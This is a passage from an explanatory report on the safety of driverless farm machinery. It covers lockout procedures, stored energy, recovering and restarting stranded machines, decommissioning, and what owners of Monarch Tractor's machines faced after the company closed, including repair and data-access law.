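These stores are easy to underestimate. A drum with 200 kg of steel at a radius of 0.3 m, turning at 800 revolutions a minute, holds about 63 kJ, seven times as much as the kiwifruit platform at full speed. A header that drops from a height of 1 m lands in 0.45 seconds. The capacitors in the drive electronics stay charged after the isolator opens, and their voltage takes a time

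*t* = *RC* ln(*V*₀/*V*)

to fall from *V*₀ to *V*, where *C* is the capacitance and *R* the resistance of the circuit that discharges them. With 1 millifarad and 50,000 ohms, the voltage needs 95 seconds to fall from 400 V to 60 V, a common limit for safe contact with direct current. These inputs are illustrative, and the maker should print the real waiting times beside the isolator.

Section 1.6.3 lets some circuits stay connected, for instance to hold a part in place or protect information, if the maker takes special steps to keep the operator safe. The memory that stores the logs can therefore keep its power, but any circuit that can turn the drum has to be disconnected.

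To clear a blockage, a trained person on site would work through these steps:

1. Phone the supervisor, who stops the harvester and agrees to send it no more commands.
2. Wait for the tools to stop, select manual mode at the machine and lower the header while the hydraulics still have power.
3. Open and padlock each isolator. Everyone who will work on the harvester adds their own padlock and keeps the key.
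4. Release the stored energy, or hold it with props and pins.
5. With everybody clear, try to start the harvester from its panel, the hand-held remote and the supervisor's tablet. Then set every control back to "off" and check the voltage.
6. Clear the straw with tools, not hands.
7. Collect the tools, refit the guards and count everyone out. Each person removes only their own padlock.
8. Reconnect the power and run the tools slowly in manual mode before the harvester goes back to autonomous work.

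A routine written for a combine with a driver won't include the tablet in step 5. A driverless machine has at least one set of controls that the person doing the work can't see, so the test has to include those controls.

The procedure might take 15 minutes, and people will be tempted to skip it because four blockages in a day would use up an hour of harvesting time. A power reverser, which runs the conveyor backwards, reduces the temptation because it clears many blockages without anyone reaching in. The supervisor is not permitted to run it remotely, but somebody on site can do so by holding down a button in manual mode.

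### Why a stop button or an app is not enough

Monarch Tractor's (2024) operator guide for the electric MK-V describes an emergency stop that comes close to isolation. Pressing the button on either rear fender disengages the drive, cuts the high voltage and releases the pressure in the hydraulic accumulators. However, an operator can cancel the stop during the first 20 seconds by following instructions on the tractor's screen.

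This feature helps a driver who presses the button by accident, but it endangers a worker who has pressed it from the ground and is already bending over the mower, because anyone who reaches the screen can undo the stop. Even after the 20 seconds, the machine is not locked out. For maintenance, the guide separately tells workers to turn off the 12-volt battery, make sure the power take-off (the shaft that drives the implement) has stopped, and relieve hydraulic pressure before disconnecting a line, because escaping fluid can penetrate the skin. It also warns that a raised implement can sink as its hydraulics leak, so anyone working underneath needs solid supports.

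An "off" button in an app is weaker still. It only sends a request to software, and the screen may show "off" while the drive still has power. Someone else with a login can also turn the machine back on. According to the researcher in the Yarbo case, an attacker could restart a mower even after an emergency stop.

A small movement can cause an injury. If a conveyor draws straw in at 2 m/s and the person pulling on it takes half a second to let go, the straw carries their hand a metre towards the drum. A padlock prevents this because it cannot be opened remotely.

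### Approaching and moving a stranded machine

A machine that has stopped by itself may be about to start again. Before anyone walks up to it, the supervisor should block its restart and stay on the phone with the person on site. That person first looks from a distance for smoke, leaking fluid, a fallen power line and anyone who may be hurt. They then approach from the uphill side, press the nearest emergency stop button, wait for the tools to stop moving and chock the wheels.

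If the machine has pinned someone, cutting all its power may also disable the hydraulics that could lift the load off them. The farm therefore needs a way to raise the machine without the machine's own power, such as a hand pump or a jack, kept close to where the machine is working. Monarch Tractor requires people who operate or supervise its tractor in driverless mode to learn first aid and how to free a worker trapped underneath. For ordinary lifting, Monarch specifies a jack rated for at least five tons, with stands and wheel chocks.

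The easiest way to move a stranded machine is to drive it slowly in manual mode, but a machine with a dead computer may not allow this. The Monarch guide warns that a disabled tractor has no steering, and that nobody should drag it or try to tow it alone. The company's farewell statement, in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor Releases Statement Following Reports of Shutting Down*, lists "by-wire systems" among its achievements. These systems replace mechanical links with electronic signals, which probably explains why a disabled tractor cannot be steered.

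Brakes that clamp when the power fails create another difficulty. The force needed to pull a machine up a slope is

*F* = *mg*(sin *θ* + *c* cos *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle of the slope and *c* is the resistance of the ground. For the 5.59-tonne Kubota combine on a 10% slope of soft soil, with *c* at 0.1, the force is about 11 kN if the combine can roll. If its brakes are locked and it slides, *c* may be 0.6, and the force rises to 38 kN. Somebody therefore has to release the brakes by hand, and from then on nothing holds the machine except the recovery vehicle. On a firm 10% slope, a combine that breaks loose could reach almost 9 km/h in five seconds. The crew should connect a rigid tow bar first and release the brakes last.

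Recovery crews also need to know the machine's correct weight. The Monarch guide recommends a tow truck rated to lift "the 5,000-pound tractor", but its specifications give 5,200 pounds. Ten 55-pound ballast plates bring this to 5,750 pounds (2.6 tonnes), excluding any implement or liquid in the tyres.

### Preserving the records and permitting a restart

Recovery can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A machine that records four cameras at 2 Mbit/s each onto 64 GB of storage overwrites its oldest video after less than 18 hours of running, so footage of an incident is gone after two more days of work. If nobody is in danger, the crew should photograph the wheels, the tools and the position of every control before moving anything. They should then save the logs and video to a drive that the farm keeps, as they would after a near miss.

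The copy matters because the maker may hold the only other one. In its guide, Monarch asks owners to report an accident by phone so that it can gather video and photographs. A maker whose detector was faulty has an interest in how people interpret this evidence, and the maker may no longer exist by the time a court asks for the evidence.

Who may permit a restart depends on the reason for the stop:

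| Reason for the stop | Who may permit a restart | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | Supervisor | A current view and working protective devices |
| Emergency stop | Trained person at the machine | They have found the reason and checked underneath |
| Blockage or repair | Person in charge of the isolation | All padlocks are off, and any new safety part has passed the maker's test |
| Collision, tip-over or fire | Competent mechanic and farm manager together | They have checked brakes, steering, battery and sensors |
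| Serious injury | The investigating authority, then the mechanic and manager | The authority has released the machine |

The supervisor should not be the one who decides after a collision, because they may have caused it.

Returning a machine to autonomous work is a separate decision from returning it to use. The Grain Producers Australia code requires the maker's calibration and validation tests both after a repair and when a machine returns to autonomous service. It also suggests restricted operating modes after certain less critical faults. For example, a harvester with a new camera could work at 5 km/h in an empty field for its first day.

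A damaged battery can catch fire hours after the damage, so it requires a longer wait. After a tip-over, owners of a Monarch tractor have to leave it idle for at least 24 hours with the 12-volt battery off, check for leaks and send photographs to the company. They must not charge the main battery until Monarch has inspected it. These precautions were sensible, but Monarch no longer has inspectors to carry out the last step.

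### Taking a machine out of use for good

The European Union's Regulation defines a machine's lifetime to include disabling, scrapping and any digital modifications the maker foresaw. The instructions must explain how to keep the machine safe throughout this lifetime, so a manual that ends with annual servicing is incomplete. However, the definition sets no minimum number of years and does not require the maker to stay in business.

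The order of the steps matters. A technician who erases the software first may leave a machine that nobody can steer onto a trailer.

1. Copy the logs, maps and accident records that the owner may still need.
2. Drive the machine to a hard surface where spills can't reach a drain, then isolate it.
3. Empty and rinse the spray tank, and drain the fuel, oil and coolant. Check the tyres too, since Monarch recommends filling them with beet juice or calcium chloride solution as ballast.
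4. Have a qualified technician remove the batteries and send them to an authorised recycler or to a new use.
5. Remove the machine from the owner's account, and revoke every user, card, paired tablet and dealer login. Cancel its SIM card and positioning subscription.
6. Erase the maps, video and stored Wi-Fi passwords. Deleting files may leave the contents readable, so destroy the storage if the maker has no tested erasing function.
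7. Remove the drive controller and safety controller, label the machine as scrapped and record its serial number.

A technician should check step 5 by trying to log in with an old tablet and then sending a start command. If the maker's server no longer responds, the owner can't revoke access there and has to take out the modem, because pulling only the SIM card leaves the Wi-Fi working.

Step 7 stops a later buyer from refilling the fluids, fitting a battery and ending up with a driverless machine that has no maps, no updates and an unknown history. The controllers can be reused as spare parts, but only with a record of their faults and software version.

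An owner may instead want to retire only the autonomous functions and keep driving the machine. The technician disables autonomous mode in hardware, for example by removing the unit that sends autonomous steering commands, and tests the brakes, steering and red buttons again. A label at the driver's seat should state that the machine no longer detects people. Otherwise, someone who remembers it stopping for them may step out in front of it.

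### What happened to Monarch's tractors

All of these steps are harder when the manufacturer has gone. Monarch, whose Californian field trial never produced the evidence regulators wanted, left more than 500 machines with customers. Its co-founder Praveen Penmetsa gave that figure in AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’* and said the machines had logged 130,000 hours of use. That is roughly 260 hours per machine, or 4% of the 6,500 hours the tractor's warranty covers.

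Monarch failed in stages. Foxconn, which built its tractors, sold its Ohio factory in August 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry*. On 19 November, Monarch filed state notices laying off 97 workers at two addresses in Livermore, effective the same day, The Mendocino Voice reported. In April 2026 it shut its headquarters. Even the first tractors, which had left the production line in December 2022, still had months left on their four-year warranty and more than six years on the main battery's ten-year warranty.

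Support had declined before the closure. Penmetsa told AgFunderNews that once Monarch decided to move from building tractors to licensing software, "it was hard to support them". A farm that waits for a bankruptcy notice before making its own arrangements will therefore be late. Layoffs, the loss of a factory and unanswered service calls are earlier signs.

The software went to a new owner without the tractors. Monarch announced that a large equipment manufacturer, which Bloomberg identified as Caterpillar, had bought its vehicle platform, perception software and electrification systems. Thorpe's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* reports that US patent filings confirm the transfer, which included patents on obstacle avoidance and control by a remote operator. Neither company commented. Caterpillar sold its farm tractor brand in 2002, and Thorpe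 expects the technology to end up in construction equipment. The buyer therefore has little commercial reason to maintain a person detector for vineyard tractors.

According to iFixit's repair page *MK V Tractor*, Caterpillar has not announced any support for existing owners, and nobody has released useful service information. Tractors in varying condition have been sold at auction, and a group on GitHub is trying to keep them running. In iFixit's *Answers With Device "Monarch Tractor"* (2026), one person was looking for a workshop manual and a repairer near San Francisco Bay. Another had spent six months working out how the electronic controls function so they could build a repair app.

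That work could keep useful tractors out of the scrapyard, but it could also bring back faults that the maker never fixed. Patrick O'Connor, an organic winegrower and early customer, said his tractors veered off course and damaged his vines, and called them "actually quite dangerous". In the same newspaper story, Walter Duflock of the Western Growers Association repeated a secondhand report that they did not stop fast enough. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer that paid more than $770,000 for ten of the tractors, claims in a lawsuit that they could not work autonomously at all. Penmetsa maintains that the technology worked and that the business model was at fault, citing the tractors' success in pushing feed on dairy farms. No court has yet settled the matter, but O'Connor's account is first-hand and specific enough that a new owner should test the driverless mode from scratch before using it.

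O'Connor now uses his tractor only as a battery and for cutting wood. This is a reasonable way to take it out of autonomous use, as long as someone can still isolate the battery.

### What must work without the maker's servers

Driverless work with a Monarch tractor begins with a click on "Start" in the company's web portal, so a machine designed like this can't begin a driverless job once the portal shuts down. That is acceptable because a farm can survive without autonomous mode, but the brakes, steering and stop buttons must keep working.

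| Function | What should happen when the servers close |
|---|---|
| Red buttons, protective stops and brakes | They work as before |
| Manual steering and slow driving | They work as before |
| Lowering the header and releasing pressure | They work, with a hand-operated backup for a dead machine |
| User accounts | The owner adds and removes people at the machine |
| Logs, maps and video | The owner copies or erases them at the machine |
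| Supervisor's link | It runs directly between tablet and machine |
| Autonomous mode | It stops if the supervisor's link depended on the servers |

The last row follows from the Regulation, under which an autonomous machine must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive. If the maker routes the supervisor's link through its own server, the machine can no longer operate autonomously once the company closes and the server shuts down.

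Before paying, a buyer can test whether a machine will keep working if its maker closes. The dealer removes the SIM card and blocks Wi-Fi, and the farm uses the machine manually for a week, switching it off every night. The dealer then sets the clock on a test unit forward by two years, because digital certificates and licences expire, and a machine that passes the first test may still fail to start long after its maker has closed.

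A direct link would let autonomous mode keep working after the maker closes. The closure would not make the detector any worse, but nobody would warn the owner about faults on other farms, fix security flaws or supply the calibration test after a repair. The farm could keep using autonomous mode in empty fields while the machine passes its daily check, and stop using it at the first repair to a safety part or the first published security flaw, unless an independent specialist takes over the maker's support.

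### What repair and data-access law gives owners

Repair laws mostly give owners a claim against the maker. Since 2024, Colorado has required makers of farm equipment to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, software, tools and manuals. In the EU, tractor approval law requires makers to give independent repairers access to repair information, and since September 2025 the Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. If the maker closes, there may be nobody left to supply the manual or run the server that holds the data.

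Voluntary promises have the same limit. iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair* describes a memorandum in which John Deere pledged access to its repair tools, software and documentation, and to the codes needed to "maintain, repair, or activate" equipment. Without those codes, some machines stay in a restricted "limp mode" even after a successful repair. But the memorandum is an agreement, not a statute, and it covers only John Deere.

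John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* backs owners' repairs but opposes changes to embedded software, partly on safety grounds. This objection is fair while Deere can make the changes itself, but it would leave nobody to fix the software on a machine that its manufacturer has abandoned. The Australian code deals with this better, because it forbids operators to tamper with a machine only "while it is supported by the manufacturer" and accepts that older systems may need support from third parties.

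Third parties that take on this work also take on legal duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts a safety component supplied as a spare part if it is identical to the original and comes from the machine's own maker. If that maker no longer exists, the exemption can't apply, so a firm that sells a replacement detector for a harvester has to show that the detector complies. This protects people in the field, but it may cost too much for a fleet of 500 machines. Assuming the engineering and assessment cost €300,000, each owner would pay €600 if all of them contributed and €6,000 if only 50 did.

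Dealers have somewhat better protection than farmers. According to Precision Farming Dealer, US equipment dealer laws require a manufacturer to buy back qualifying new, unsold stock when its relationship with a dealer ends, and several Monarch dealers have sued on this basis. Dealers will get a refund only if the manufacturer can pay it, and the laws don't cover tractors already on farms.

The owner's best protection is a purchase contract that makes arrangements before the maker fails. The maker can deposit its service manuals, calibration tests and source code with an independent agent, who releases them to owners if the maker closes or ends support. The contract should bind any company that buys the technology. The deposit must also deal with *signing keys*, the secret codes that show an update is genuine, because without them owners could not load the software onto their machines. If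 the agent gave every owner the same key, one careless owner could expose the whole fleet to an attacker. A safer design lets each owner register a new key while standing at the machine, with the drive isolated and a technician present to repeat the stop tests afterwards.
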